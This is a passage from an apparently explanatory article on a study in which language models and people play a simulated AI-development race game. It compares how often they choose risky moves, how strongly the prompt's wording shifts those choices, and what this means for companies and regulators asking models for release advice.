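GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost exactly as often as people did, but the opponent's last move was of little use in predicting its choices. Claude Sonnet 5 resembled people in that respect and was much more careful. A researcher who checked only the average would have picked GPT-5.4-nano as the best stand-in for a person, and would then have been wrong about how a race responds when one player slows down. (These weights describe predictions, not causes, and the predictions for people and for GPT-5.4-nano were not very accurate.)

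The 43% for Claude Opus 5 is misleading. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Both copies did this, so the opponent's last move just reflected the level of risk. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33% of the time on average, which suggests that it also chose Safe at 60%. If so, it did better than people, at least against itself. Under the payoffs calculated earlier, two players who always choose Unsafe expect slightly more than two who always choose Safe when the maximum risk is 10%, and much less when it is 60% or 90%. Claude Opus 5 seems to have reached the better of these two outcomes at each level, whereas people chose Unsafe more than half the time at every level.

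People also differed more from one another. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of all the races into 11 common patterns of play. The human participants produced all 11, while three patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's games. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets 340 people against one model that played 60 times, and one person playing 60 times might look repetitive too. Still, the result is a good reason not to simulate a whole industry with copies of one model, since real companies have different managers, owners and habits.

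The models' apparent attitude to risk came largely from the prompt. Pham and colleagues added a sentence to it that described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Fernández Domingos and Han had already found that people's attitude to risk did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

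It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. The published test covers only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. Larger models may do much better. In a separate trial, Qwen never chose Unsafe at any level of risk when the prompt described a technology race, but it chose Unsafe up to a third of the time when the same game came with a different story.

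Two of the models also played against more than one rival. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 83% and 87% of the time. These figures don't isolate the effect of extra rivals, because adding a player also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt.

The most practical finding for a company that wants a model's advice on a release may be the one about the sentence describing the executive. The company writes the prompt, so it can describe itself as bold or cautious before asking. A regulator that later reads the advice would also need to see the prompt.
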